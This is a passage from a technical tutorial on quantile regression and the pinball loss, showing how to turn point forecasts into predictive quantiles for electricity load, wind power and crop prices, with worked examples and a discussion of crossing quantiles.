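F can jump past τ without ever equalling it. If 60% of days are dry, the distribution function of daily rainfall jumps from 0 to 0.6 at 0 mm, so no q satisfies F(q) = 0.5. The excess-loss formula still holds. The expected loss has slope −0.5 below 0 mm and at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 above it, so 0 mm is its only minimiser. It is also the smallest y with F(y) ≥ 0.5.

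F can also be flat at height τ. For example, a generator might fail with probability 0.1, producing nothing, and otherwise produce between 300 and 400 MW. F is then 0.1 from 0 up to 300 MW, so at τ = 0.1 the expected loss has zero slope over that range, and every value from 0 to 300 MW minimises it.

Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, cover both cases by defining the τ-quantile as the set of all t for which P(Y ≤ t) ≥ τ and P(Y ≥ t) ≥ 1 − τ. This set is always a closed interval, often a single point, and they prove that it is exactly the set of minimisers of the expected pinball loss. Y has zero probability of falling strictly inside the interval. When a single number is needed, the usual convention is to take the smallest.

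A quantile can also be unstable next to a flat stretch. The generator's quantile is 0 MW at τ = 0.09 and just above 300 MW at τ = 0.11.

### Ten errors by hand

With a sample of past errors, the forecaster minimises the total loss over the sample instead of an expectation. Take these ten errors, already sorted:

−6, −4, −3, −2, −2, −1, 0, 2, 5, 11.

Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 4.69. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation has a 0.75-quantile of 0.674 × 4.69 = 3.16. The table gives the total pinball loss at τ = 0.75 for four candidate values c.

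| Candidate c | Loss from errors above c | Loss from errors below c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 × 18 = 13.5 | 0.25 × 18 = 4.5 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.75 × 12 = 9 | 0.25 × 32 = 8 | 17 |
| 3.16 (Gaussian) | 0.75 × 9.68 = 7.26 | 0.25 × 41.28 = 10.32 | 17.58 |
| 5 | 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 | 0.25 × 56 = 14 | 18.5 |

The total is smallest at c = 2, the eighth smallest error. When c is between two neighbouring errors, with k of the n errors below it, raising c changes the total by k(1 − τ) − (n − k)τ = k − nτ per unit. Here nτ = 7.5. When c is between 0 and 2, seven errors are below it, so the total falls by 0.5 per unit. When c is between 2 and 5, eight errors are below it, so the total rises by 0.5 per unit.

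At τ = 0.9, nτ = 9. Nine errors lie below any c between 5 and 11, so the slope of the total loss is zero there and every value from 5 to 11 has the same total loss, 11. The smallest-value convention gives 5. The Gaussian 0.9-quantile, 6.01, is also in this range, so on these ten errors it has the same pinball loss as 5 and 11.

Since only the count of errors on each side matters, changing the largest error from 11 to 100 leaves the 0.75-quantile at 2. The same change raises the mean to 8.9 and the standard deviation to 30.5, which moves the Gaussian 0.75-quantile from 3.16 to 29.5. This robustness helps if the extreme error was a typing mistake. If it was a real event that will happen again, the 0.75-quantile is still right, but protecting against such events requires a higher quantile.

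### One quantile for every situation

For ten errors, sorting is a simpler way to find the quantile. But when the quantile should depend on other variables, each combination of temperature, hour and season may occur only once, so sorting no longer works and the minimisation still does. In *Regression Quantiles*, Bassett and Koenker (1978) started from the minimisation problem that yields ordinary sample quantiles and replaced the constant c with a linear function of the regressors. Median regression was much older. Boscovich had minimised absolute errors in the 18th century, and Edgeworth had proposed a general version in 1888. But as far as Koenker is aware, nobody before then had seen a reason to fit any quantile except the median.

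Let g(x) be a prediction that may depend on the situation x. Its expected loss is an average over situations:

E[ρ_τ(Y − g(x))] = average over x of E[ρ_τ(Y − g(x)) | x].

If g can be any function, its value at one x does not constrain its value at another. The forecaster can therefore minimise each term of the average separately, and by the earlier argument the best value at each x is the τ-quantile of Y given x. So minimising the overall average over all functions gives the correct quantile at every x, except possibly on a set of x values with probability zero.

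On the calm and volatile evenings from earlier sections, the true 0.9-quantiles (1.28 and 3.84) give an expected loss of 0.351. The best single number for all evenings is 2.58, which gives an expected loss of 0.421, 20% higher. It covers exactly 90% of evenings overall, but 99.5% of the calm ones and 80.5% of the volatile ones. Letting g depend on the type of evening removes both the extra loss and the uneven coverage.

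### When the chosen family is too simple

In practice the forecaster searches a limited family of functions, most often linear functions x′β, where β is a vector of coefficients. If the true quantile is linear in x, minimising the expected loss over linear functions finds it. If not, the result is the linear function with the lowest expected loss, which only approximates the true quantile.

Angrist, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2004), in *Quantile Regression under Misspecification, with an Application to the U.S. Wage Structure*, answered this question. Write Q(x) for the true quantile and Δ(x) = x′β − Q(x) for the gap between the fitted value and the truth. They show that the coefficients that minimise the expected pinball loss also minimise the expected value of w(x)·Δ(x)², with weights

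w(x) = ∫₀¹ (1 − u) f(Q(x) + uΔ(x) | x) du,

where f is the density of Y given x. Their theorem follows from the area formula. When Y has a density, F(t) − τ is the probability between Q and t. Substituting this and swapping the order of integration turns the area into exactly w·Δ². Quantile regression is thus a least-squares fit to the unknown quantile curve, and it works hardest to be accurate in situations where outcomes are dense near the quantile.

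When the gap is small, w(x) is close to half the density at the true quantile. This approximation can be inaccurate when the gap is large. The density at the 0.9-quantile is three times as high on calm evenings as on volatile ones, so fixed weights of three to one would give a best single number of 1.92. The actual best number is 2.58, because the density on calm evenings falls quickly from 1.28 up to 2.58, while the density on volatile evenings rises from 3.84 down to 2.58.

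Angrist and colleagues tested how good the approximation is on the 1980 US census, using the log earnings and years of schooling of men aged 40 to 49. Schooling takes only a few values and the census is very large, so they could read the quantiles at each level of schooling directly from the data and compare them with the straight lines from quantile regression. The lines fitted reasonably well at the five quantile levels tested, from 0.10 to 0.90. The weights were fairly even, and an ordinary least-squares line through the observed quantiles was almost the same as the quantile regression line.

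The fit was worst for men with the most schooling. Their true 0.1-quantile lay below its fitted line and their true 0.9-quantile lay above its fitted line, so an 80% interval between the two lines would have been too narrow for them. The fixed-variance Gaussian has the same problem, more severely, on volatile evenings. Straight lines let the width of the interval change with schooling, but only at a constant rate.

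A wrong family also invalidates the usual standard errors of the coefficients, except at the median. In the census data, the usual formula understated the standard errors, most at the 0.10 and 0.90 levels.

### What an intercept guarantees

Even a badly chosen linear family has one useful property. At the minimum, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to each coefficient is zero. By the same reasoning as for a single q, this means

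E[(τ − 1{Y ≤ x′β}) x] = 0.

The term in brackets is the coverage error, the stated level minus an indicator for whether the outcome fell at or below the prediction. The condition has one equation for each regressor. If the family has an intercept, one regressor is the constant 1, and its equation is P(Y ≤ x′β) = τ. Overall coverage in the population is therefore exactly τ, however poor the linear approximation. The remaining equations then make the coverage error uncorrelated with every regressor.

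For a regressor that is 1 on volatile evenings and 0 on calm ones, the equations guarantee the right coverage in each group. For a continuous regressor, the guarantee is weaker. Suppose cold, mild and hot days are equally common, with temperature coded as −1, 0 and 1. A linear 0.9-quantile could cover 87% of cold days, 96% of mild ones and 87% of hot ones. The average is 90% and the correlation with temperature is zero, so both equations hold, yet coverage is wrong on every kind of day. Adding the square of temperature as a regressor adds a third equation, and the only coverage that satisfies all three is 90% on each kind of day. A forecaster can therefore choose regressors by including the variables, or functions of them, across which coverage has to be right.

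The sample version is nearly as exact. Koenker states that if the family has p coefficients and no more than p observations lie exactly on the fitted surface, the share strictly below it is between τ − p/n and τ. For the ten errors, p = 1 and the range is 65% to 75%. Seven of them, or 70%, are strictly below the fitted value of 2. With 1,000 errors and five coefficients, the range at τ = 0.9 is 89.5% to 90%. These ranges apply to the data used for the fit. Coverage on new data tends to be lower, and a later section explains why.

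### Other losses with the same minimiser

The pinball loss is not the only loss that the quantile minimises. Take any increasing function g and apply it to both the prediction and the outcome:

S(q, y) = (1{y ≤ q} − τ)(g(q) − g(y)).

With g(t) = t this is the pinball loss. With g(t) = log t the loss depends only on the ratio of prediction to outcome, so predicting 50 when the outcome is 100 gives the same loss as predicting 500 when the outcome is 1,000. The minimiser does not change, because the slope of the expected loss is g′(q)(F(q) − τ), which has the same sign as before. Gneiting calls these losses generalised piecewise linear and reviews proofs by Thomson and Saerens that, under mild smoothness conditions, any loss for which the quantile is always the best prediction must have this form.

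*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that every loss in this family is a mixture of simple losses, each with its own threshold θ. A simple loss is 1 − τ if only the prediction is above θ, τ if only the outcome is above θ, and zero otherwise. In the reserve example, θ is one particular megawatt, say the 24,500th, and the loss is 1 − τ if that megawatt is committed but not needed and τ if it is needed but not committed. The pinball loss adds up these losses with equal weight on every megawatt, and a different g weights some megawatts more than others.

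The choice of g makes no difference if the model can represent the true quantile in every situation, but it does if the model family is too simple. The condition at the minimum then weights each observation by g′(x′β), so a logarithmic loss, for example, gives more weight to low predictions. An intercept no longer makes overall coverage exact, because that guarantee relies on g′ being constant. The plain pinball loss is therefore a good choice for fitting unless the user's own costs suggest another loss.

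Some apparently harmless changes to the loss move its minimiser. A forecaster worried about large outcomes might multiply each case's loss by the size of the outcome. Gneiting proves that the best prediction is then the quantile of a different distribution, with density proportional to y·f(y). If Y is exponential with mean 1, its 0.9-quantile is 2.30, but the weighted loss is smallest at 3.89, which is about the 0.98-quantile of Y. The absolute percentage error, popular in business, divides by the outcome instead, so it favours forecasts below the median. Weights that depend only on x don't move the minimiser if the family is rich enough, because they multiply the loss by a constant at each x.

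If we square the distances but keep the unequal weights, the minimiser is the expectile, which Newey and Powell introduced in 1987. For the ten errors, the 0.75-expectile is 2.29, not far from the quantile. But like the mean, the expectile depends on the distances to the errors, so it jumps to 24.1 when the largest error changes from 11 to 100.

### How near-minimal loss bounds the distance to the quantile

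A fit to finite data never reaches the minimum expected loss exactly. A forecaster who gets close to the minimum would like to know that the fitted quantile is close to the true one. If Y has a density f near the quantile, F(t) − τ is roughly f(q*)(t − q*), and the area formula gives

L(q) − L(q*) ≈ ½ f(q*)(q − q*)².

Turned around, the distance from the quantile is roughly √(2 × excess loss / f(q*)).

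Steinwart and Christmann make this rigorous for predictions that vary with x. They assume that outcomes lie in a known range, rescaled to [−1, 1]. Suppose that for every x, the probability within a distance s of the quantile is at least b·s on each side, for all s up to some α. Their theorem then implies that the root-mean-square distance between the fitted and true quantiles is at most 2√(excess loss / (bα)). To halve this bound, the excess loss must fall to a quarter of its value.

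Their general theorem also covers less regular distributions. Where F jumps past τ, as with the rainfall median, the distance shrinks in proportion to the excess loss, much faster than the square root. Where the density falls to zero at the quantile, the distance shrinks more slowly than the square root. Their proof requires a limited range of outcomes, so the bound does not cover a normal distribution, but the approximation with ½ f(q*) does.

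The density in these formulas matters most at extreme quantile levels, where outcomes are sparse. For example, suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW and the predicted quantile is 200 MW too low.

| Level τ | Minimum expected loss (MW) | Excess loss from predicting 200 MW too low (MW) | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 399 | 8.0 | 42.1% |
| 0.9 | 175 | 3.8 | 86.0% |
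| 0.99 | 27 | 0.6 | 98.3% |

At the 0.99 level, the mistake raises the chance of a shortfall from 1% to 1.7%, which a network operator would care about, but it raises the average pinball loss by only 0.6 MW. On the 98.3% of evenings when the outcome is below both values, the wrong quantile's loss is 2 MW smaller than the right one's. On the 1% of evenings when the outcome is above both, its loss is 198 MW larger. In about one in five samples of 100 evenings, no outcome exceeds the wrong quantile, so it has the smaller loss on every evening.

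## Fitting quantiles to the forecast errors, step by step

Four steps turn a mean forecast into a predictive τ-quantile.

1. Collect past forecasts that the system issued before the outcomes happened, and compute each error eᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ).
2. Choose regressors zᵢ that were available when each forecast went out and that may affect the error. One of them is the constant 1.
3. For each level τ, find the coefficients β_τ that minimise Σ ρ_τ(eᵢ − zᵢ′β).
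4. For a new case with forecast f(x) and regressors z, issue f(x) + z′β_τ.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (de Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues, 2023) applies this formula to net-load, which is electricity demand minus wind and solar output. It forecasts the mean with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each explanatory variable, and then fits linear quantile regressions to the model's errors.

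### Errors from forecasts made in advance

A model's errors on its own training data are too small, because fitting pulls the forecasts towards the outcomes used to measure those errors. In a linear regression with p coefficients and n observations that all have equal influence on the fit, raising one outcome by 1 MW raises its own fitted value by p/n MW. With 20 coefficients and 100 observations, the increase is 0.2 MW.

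If the outcomes vary around their true means with variance σ², the training residuals have variance σ²(1 − p/n). Forecast errors for new outcomes at the same x have variance σ²(1 + p/n), because the estimated coefficients add their own error. For normal errors and n = 100, quantiles taken from the residuals perform as follows.

| Coefficients | Standard deviation of residuals | Standard deviation of new errors | Coverage of a 90% interval built from residuals |
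|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97σ | 1.02σ | 88% |
| 20 | 0.89σ | 1.10σ | 82% |
| 50 | 0.71σ | 1.22σ | 66% |

With 100 coefficients, the residuals would all be zero. A large neural network can also bring its training errors close to zero, and they are then almost useless for judging its forecasts.

The best source of errors is therefore an archive of forecasts exactly as the system issued them. Without one, the forecaster can replay the past by fitting the model to data up to some date, forecasting beyond that date, then moving the date forward and repeating. The replay has to use the inputs that were available at each date. A demand forecast replayed with measured temperatures, instead of the temperature forecasts available then, will have errors that are too small.

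Lee and Scholtes, whose 90 errors came from a replay of this kind, insist on a window of fixed length. If the window grows, later forecasts use more data than earlier ones, so the share of the error due to parameter estimation shrinks over time and the collected errors do not share one distribution. A shorter window leaves more errors to collect but gives poorer forecasts. With 120 observations, they found that windows of 20 to 30 gave credible coverage.

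There is evidence on the other side. Zaborowski and colleagues post-processed the forecasts of three standard time-series models in four ways, one of them quantile regression, and tried each combination with training residuals and with replayed errors. The residuals gave better scores in 11 of the 12 combinations. However, these were not raw residuals. After fitting the quantiles, they multiplied each quantile's distance from the median by

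(the model's own standard deviation for the forecast) / (the standard deviation of its residuals).

The shape of the distribution therefore comes from the residuals, and its width from the model's variance formula. For the model with 20 coefficients, the factor would be √(1.2/0.8) = 1.22, which raises coverage from 82% back to 90%. The three models also have few parameters, so their residuals need little correction, and residuals take no extra computation, whereas a replay requires refitting the model repeatedly. This doesn't work for a neural network, which has no such variance formula and may have fitted its training data almost exactly. For most black-box systems, step 1 still requires held-out errors.

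### Choosing the regressors

If the constant is the only regressor, step 3 returns the ordinary quantile of the past errors, and every forecast gets an interval of the same width. Risk managers call this historical simulation. Adding another regressor lets the quantile vary with its value.

The first candidate predictor is the point forecast itself. For electricity prices, *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (2025) fits each quantile as a straight line in the point forecast, with a separate line for each hour of the day. This lets the relationship differ between night and the evening peak, but it leaves only 365 cases per line from a year of data, of which three or four lie above the 0.99 quantile.

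Other candidate regressors are the lead time, the season and a measure of current volatility, such as the average size of the last week's errors or the disagreement among several weather forecasts. The volatility measure should be on the scale of a standard deviation. If the error is e = s(z)·ε, where s(z) is its spread and ε has the same distribution in every case, then the τ-quantile of e is s(z) times the τ-quantile of ε, which is linear in z only if s is. For the disagreement among weather forecasts, the standard deviation S is usually a better regressor than the variance S².

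A plausible regressor may not improve the fit. Isengildina-Massa, Irwin and Good (2010), in *Quantile Regression Estimates of Confidence Intervals for WASDE Price Forecasts*, studied the crop price forecasts of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). They expected larger errors in years when stocks were low relative to use, because prices are then more sensitive to news. But this ratio had very little effect on the error quantiles, and they dropped it. The price level and a measure of price volatility did not improve the fit either.

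### Solving for the coefficients

The pinball loss has a corner at zero, so the forecaster can't set a derivative to zero and solve, as in least squares. But the loss consists of two straight lines, which makes the problem a linear program: the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. Split each deviation from the fitted quantile into a part above, uᵢ, and a part below, vᵢ, and

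minimise Σ [τuᵢ + (1 − τ)vᵢ]

subject to eᵢ = zᵢ′β + uᵢ − vᵢ, uᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

At the minimum, uᵢ and vᵢ are never both positive, because lowering both by the same amount would keep the constraint satisfied and reduce the total by that amount, since τ + (1 − τ) = 1. So one of them is zero, the other is the size of the deviation, and the objective equals the summed pinball loss. With n errors and p coefficients, the program has p + 2n variables and n constraints. Zaborowski and colleagues solve their program with the general-purpose solver HiGHS.

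Suppose that, of the ten errors in the previous section, −2, −2, −1, 0 and 2 came from calm evenings and −6, −4, −3, 5 and 11 from volatile ones. Let z consist of the constant and an indicator that is 1 on volatile evenings. At τ = 0.75 the best coefficients are 0 for the constant and 5 for the indicator, so the fitted quantile is 0 on calm evenings and 5 on volatile ones. The total loss is 14.25 (2.75 from calm evenings and 11.5 from volatile ones), compared with 17 for the best single number.

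Each fitted value equals one of the errors. This is a general property, because a linear program always has a solution at a corner of the region the constraints allow, and at a corner the fitted function passes through at least as many observations as it has coefficients, provided no regressor is redundant. For the last step, if tomorrow's forecast is 240 and the evening will be volatile, the predictive 0.75-quantile is 245.

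With many evenings from the earlier calm-and-volatile example, the fit at levels 0.05 and 0.95 approaches ±1.645 on calm evenings and ±4.935 on volatile ones. Coverage is 90% on each kind of evening, and the average width is 6.58, against 7.36 for the fixed-variance Gaussian. Quantile regression with only a constant would give ±3.84, a width of 7.68. The indicator must be available in advance, which rules out a label assigned after seeing the error.

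### Why a poor forecast still gives valid quantiles

The τ-quantile of the error given x is the τ-quantile of Y given x minus f(x), by the identity in the first section. Adding f(x) back gives the τ-quantile of Y given x, so f need not be the mean or even be accurate. If the forecast is always zero, the errors equal the outcomes and the method becomes ordinary quantile regression.

The harm from a poor forecast depends on the regressors. In Gneiting's simulated weather, the state μ is standard normal and the outcome is normal around μ with variance 1, so an ideal 90% interval has width 3.29.

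- *A timid forecaster* always issues half of μ. With only a constant, the 90% interval has width 3.68 and covers 80% of outcomes on days when μ is 2. With f as a regressor, the fit finds that the error rises one for one with the forecast, doubles the forecast in effect, and recovers the ideal interval.
- *A noisy forecaster* issues μ plus unrelated noise of variance 1. With f as a regressor, the interval has width 4.03. It covers exactly 90% of outcomes for any value of the forecast, but the noise has destroyed information that no function of f can restore.

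When f is the only regressor and the family of functions is rich enough, the minimiser is the τ-quantile of Y given the forecast value. The fitted quantiles are then calibrated given f(x), which is the notion of calibration that Gneiting and Resin accept, but not given everything known. For example, the noisy forecaster's interval covers 81% on days when μ is 2. If the user knows μ, or any other x that helps predict the error, it should go into z.

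### Regressing errors or regressing outcomes

Many forecasters skip the errors and regress the outcome on the forecast. In an unpenalised linear model with f among the regressors, this gives the same quantiles, and the proof takes a few lines. Let z = (f, w), where w holds the constant and all other regressors. The error regression chooses β to minimise

Σ ρ_τ(yᵢ − fᵢ − zᵢ′β).

Define γ as β with 1 added to the coefficient on f. Then fᵢ + zᵢ′β = zᵢ′γ for every i, and the sum becomes

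Σ ρ_τ(yᵢ − zᵢ′γ),

which is the objective of the outcome regression. Every β corresponds to exactly one γ, so the two minimisations are one problem in different coordinates. The predictive quantile f + z′β equals z′γ, and the only change is that the coefficient on f differs by 1.

The proof needs only that f be a linear combination of the regressors. If f = z′a for some vector a, set γ = β + a. This covers a forecast from a linear regression on the same variables. It also covers the entry that won both the load and the price tracks of the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014, which *Fast calibrated additive quantile regression* (2017) describes. Its makers fitted models of the mean, then regressed the load on the fitted effects, one quantile at a time. Since those effects and a constant add up to the mean forecast, regressing the forecast's errors on the effects and a constant would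 have given the same predictive quantiles.

If f is not one of the regressors or a linear combination of them, the two regressions give different quantiles, because the error regression fixes the coefficient on f at 1 and the outcome regression fixes it at 0. In the simulated weather, with a perfect forecast of μ and only a constant as regressor, the error regression gives the ideal intervals, of width 3.29, while the outcome regression gives the historical forecaster's intervals, of width 4.65.

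Penalties have the same effect, but gradually. A penalty such as the lasso adds the absolute size of the coefficients to the loss, which pulls them towards zero. With zero coefficients, the error regression adds a constant to the forecast, while the outcome regression ignores the forecast. As the penalty grows, the two fits go from identical quantiles to interval widths of 3.29 for the error regression and 4.65 for the outcome regression.

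Decision trees differ for another reason. A tree sorts the cases into groups, called leaves, and predicts one constant in each. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 300 MW everywhere, and a leaf contains forecasts spread evenly over 1,000 MW. Outcomes in that leaf have a standard deviation of 416 MW, because the spread of the forecasts adds to that of the errors. A tree fitted to outcomes therefore gives intervals roughly 40% too wide. A tree fitted to errors needs no split here. If tomorrow's demand forecast is the highest ever, f plus an error quantile can also exceed every past outcome, whereas a quantile from a leaf of past outcomes cannot.

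Neural networks usually start with small weights and stop training early, which has much the same effect as a penalty. So for trees and networks, fitting the errors is the better default when the forecast is reasonably good. The advantage shrinks if the forecast is badly scaled, like the timid forecaster's, because the trees or network must then learn a correction that a linear model can make with one coefficient.

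### Keeping the forecaster frozen

A frozen forecaster's parameters stay fixed while the quantiles are fitted, so its users keep the point forecast they already rely on. Another reason to fit the quantiles separately is that observations are sparser in the tails than around the mean, as de Vilmarest and colleagues note. They therefore fit a rich model to the mean and only a simple linear one to the quantiles, which also takes less computing than fitting a full additive model at every quantile level.

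Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same case for neural forecasters in *The Forecast After the Forecast*. They argue that retraining a deployed model is expensive and may destabilise it, so they leave it unchanged and train a very small network on the pinball loss. For each lead time, this network outputs an offset from the point forecast, kept within a fixed bound, and the gaps between successive quantiles.

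*Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) lists several larger models: forests of decision trees, gradient boosting (which adds up many small trees, each correcting the last) and recurrent neural networks. In that literature they mostly predict the load directly, but the same software can fit the errors instead, because the pinball loss of predicting f + g for an outcome y equals the loss of predicting g for the error y − f.

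The four-step method can also correct a quantile forecast, used in place of f. *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) trains a separate boosted model for each quantile level τ from 0.1 to 0.9, then adds the τ-quantile of that model's errors over the latest 30 days to its next prediction. The correction's only regressor is a constant.

Freezing the forecaster has two drawbacks. As with the noisy forecaster, the quantile regression can't use information the forecaster discarded unless z contains it. The error quantiles are also fitted to one version of the forecaster, so an upgrade that improves the point forecast makes them wrong.

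### Error quantiles that depend on lead time

The econometric use of the method goes back to James Taylor and Derek Bunn, who wanted prediction intervals for exponential smoothing. Their paper *A Quantile Regression Approach to Generating Prediction Intervals* (1999) starts from the fact that exponential smoothing has no formal procedure for identifying the process behind the data. The textbook variance formula therefore relies on an unchecked assumption that the method is optimal for the series.

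But such formulas suggest how errors grow. For simple exponential smoothing with weight α on the latest observation, the variance h steps ahead is σ²(1 + (h − 1)α²). With α = 0.3, the standard deviation ten steps ahead is 1.35 times that of one step ahead. Taylor and Bunn kept only the idea that the error quantiles are functions of the lead time. They pooled errors from all lead times and regressed them on functions of h, separately for each quantile level, so the data determine both how fast the spread grows and whether it grows faster on one side.

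Taylor and Bunn applied this method to simple exponential smoothing, Holt's method (which adds a trend) and a version with a damped trend, on simulated and real series, and called the results "encouraging". A companion simulation study, *Investigating improvements in the accuracy of prediction intervals for combinations of forecasts* (1999), compared the method with theoretical formulas and raw error quantiles for three ways of combining forecasts. Quantile regression did best for the simple average. Lee and Scholtes object that Taylor and Bunn used fitting errors rather than true forecast errors. The objection is sound, but the bias is small for smoothing methods because they have only a few parameters.

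The gain from pooling is clearest where data are scarce. The USDA forecasts the average farm price of each harvest once a month for about a year and a half, by consensus among analysts, so no variance formula exists. Isengildina-Massa and colleagues had 27 years of corn forecasts, which is 27 errors for any given month. Pooling 17 months gave them 459 errors, and they regressed these on the month of the forecasting cycle, k, and its square. (Errors from the same year overlap, so 459 of them hold less information than 459 independent errors would.) For corn, the fitted error quantiles were

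- 0.1-quantile: −0.267 + 0.030k − 0.001k²
- 0.9-quantile: 0.236 − 0.025k + 0.001k²

as fractions of the price. In the first month these are −24% and +21%, and the paper turns a forecast of $3.40 a bushel into an 80% interval from $2.59 to $4.12.

The paper makes a mistake in the conversion that is easy to make. It defines the percentage error as (Y − f)/Y, relative to the final price, but then applies the percentages to the forecast. Solving e = (Y − f)/Y for Y gives f/(1 − e), so the interval should run from $2.75 to $4.31. Adding the error back means inverting the error definition used in the fit.

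They tested the method on the 12 harvests from 1995/96, refitting each year on all earlier errors. Before harvest, where the target was 80%, the results were:

| Crop | Coverage of USDA's published intervals | Coverage of quantile regression intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 51% | 78% |
| Soybeans | 65% | 75% |
| Wheat | 44% | 58% |

The target came from a survey of the USDA's analysts, since the department does not state a level for its intervals. Corn improved because its intervals were almost twice as wide, $0.78 against $0.40. With only twelve harvests the figures are rough, but wheat remained far short of 80%.

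### Error quantiles for wind power

For wind power, the error quantiles curve with the forecast, so a straight line fits them poorly. A turbine produces nothing in light wind and its maximum in strong wind, and output climbs steeply in between. At medium forecasts, a small error in wind speed therefore causes a large error in power. When the forecast is near zero, the outcome can be much higher but not much lower, and near capacity the reverse holds. As a result, the error quantiles are furthest apart at medium forecasts and closer together at both ends.

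Nielsen, Madsen and Nielsen (2006), in *Using Quantile Regression to Extend an Existing Wind Power Forecasting System*, handled this with splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. A spline is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, so each basis function can serve as a regressor. The fitted quantile can then curve with the forecast but remains linear in the coefficients, so the linear program doesn't change. They left the existing forecasting system, WPPT, as it was and modelled the quantiles of its errors. Their model adds up separate effects for the variables that influence the uncertainty, including the forecast horizon and the predicted level, and they also tried indicators of how predictable the weather is. Like Taylor and Bunn, they pooled errors from different lead times, and they considered only regressors available in advance.

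Taylor and Jeon (2015), in *Forecasting Wind Power Quantiles Using Conditional Kernel Estimation*, tested a version of this approach on one Spanish and two Cretan wind farms. They deliberately used a crude point forecast, the median of a distribution estimated from the latest 24 hours of output. They pooled errors from 1 to 72 hours ahead. Their regressors were the point forecast, the lead time and its square, current power and wind speed, and the products of power and wind speed with the lead time and its square. Many of the resulting quantiles were below zero or above the farm's capacity, and Taylor and Jeon moved each of these to the nearest limit.

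Even so, the upper quantiles were well calibrated. Averaged over all lead times, 95.2% of outcomes fell below the 0.95-quantile and 98.5% below the 0.99-quantile. The predicted median was too high, with 58.8% of outcomes below it, and only 3.1% fell below the 0.25-quantile. Part of that shortfall is probably because wind farms often produce no power, and no outcome can fall below a predicted quantile of zero. The average pinball loss, which does not have this problem, was 64 for the 0.25-quantile, close to the 63 for the two more elaborate methods that Taylor and Jeon tested.

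### Quantile Regression Averaging

A forecaster with several models can use all of their forecasts as regressors. Nowotarski and Weron (2013), in *Computing electricity spot price prediction intervals using quantile regression and forecast averaging*, proposed this for electricity prices, and in the published version of 2015 they named it Quantile Regression Averaging, or QRA. With forecasts f₁ to f_M of the same outcome, the predictive quantile in its usual form is

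β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β_M f_M,

with separate coefficients for each level, which the forecaster finds by minimising the pinball loss of the outcome. At τ = 0.5 this is the older practice of weighting forecasts to minimise absolute error.

By the equivalence above, regressing the errors of f₁, or of any weighted average of the forecasts, on all M forecasts gives the same price quantiles as QRA. Separating a point forecast from an error distribution first therefore makes no difference, although *Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) presents QRA's direct estimation of the price distribution as an advantage.

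Nowotarski and Weron combined 12 models of hourly prices in New Jersey and tested the intervals on 114 days.

| Method | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals ($/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, raw error quantiles | 69.7% | 96.1% | 21.28 |
| Best single model, raw error quantiles | 56.5% | 94.2% | 20.73 |
| Simple average of 12 forecasts, raw error quantiles | 58.6% | 94.4% | 25.73 |
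| QRA | 53.6% | 92.1% | 21.10 |

All the intervals cover too many outcomes, possibly because prices were calmer in the test period than before it. QRA comes closest to both targets, and its 90% intervals are much narrower than those around the simple average. The best single model's intervals are slightly narrower still, so QRA improves on that model in calibration rather than sharpness.

Disagreement among forecasts is a sign of uncertainty, but QRA uses it only in part because the width of its interval is the difference between two linear functions of the forecasts. If the interval widens as f₁ rises above f₂, it must narrow as f₁ falls below f₂. To make it widen in both cases, the forecaster has to add a regressor such as |f₁ − f₂|.

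The number of coefficients is another difficulty. Nowotarski and Weron had 224 days of forecasts before their test period. With a separate fit for each hour, only about 11 prices lie below the 0.05-quantile, yet each fit must estimate weights for 12 forecasts. Quantile Regression Machine, which *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (2025) includes alongside QRA, averages the forecasts first and uses the average as the only forecast in the regression, so each level needs only an intercept and a slope.

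A later variant combines quantile forecasts instead of point forecasts. Agrawal and O'Sullivan regress British prices on the 95th-percentile forecasts of several frozen models to get a combined 95th percentile, and do the same at every other level. This method produced the combination of a forest and a neural network that covered 65% of the hours above £200. They pool all hours of the day, refit the weights once a week, and apply a small penalty. They chose the penalty using forecasts from November and December 2024, before the test began.

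## Crossing quantiles, extreme levels and impossible values

Fitting each quantile level separately does not guarantee that the predicted quantiles are consistent with one another, so the predicted 0.25-quantile can exceed the 0.75-quantile. Estimates at levels close to 0 or 1 depend on only a few errors, and adding an error quantile to the forecast can give an impossible value, such as a negative power output.

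### How fitted quantiles cross

Suppose, with invented figures, that most past demand forecasts lie between 18 and 32 GW, and that the fitted error quantiles in MW, for a forecast of f GW, are

- 0.25-quantile: 700 − 50f
- 0.75-quantile: −700 + 50f.

At 24 GW the fitted 0.25- and 0.75-quantiles of the error are −500 and +500 MW, which is reasonable. The gap between them shrinks by 100 MW for every gigawatt the forecast falls, and it reaches zero at 14 GW. For a forecast of 12 GW, the predictive 0.25-quantile is 12,100 MW and the 0.75-quantile is 11,900 MW. Taken literally, these quantiles give a probability of −0.5 that demand falls between 11,900 and 12,100 MW. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) describes this as a locally negative density and treats it as a failure of validity, not just a numerical nuisance.

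Any two straight lines with different slopes cross somewhere. *Quantile Vector Autoregression without Crossing* (2026) cites a 2010 paper by Bondell and colleagues for the result that, if a regressor can take any value, linear quantiles that never cross must all have the same slope, so the interval has the same width everywhere. If the regressor cannot go below zero, as with a measure of volatility, the slopes can differ because the lines can fan out from zero.

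Crossing cannot happen at the centre of the data. Write the pinball loss as ρ_τ(u) = τu + max(−u, 0), and take two levels α < τ with fitted coefficients β_α and β_τ. At level α, β_α has a total loss no higher than that of β_τ, and at level τ the reverse holds. Adding the two inequalities cancels the max terms and leaves

(τ − α) Σ (zᵢ′β_τ − zᵢ′β_α) ≥ 0.

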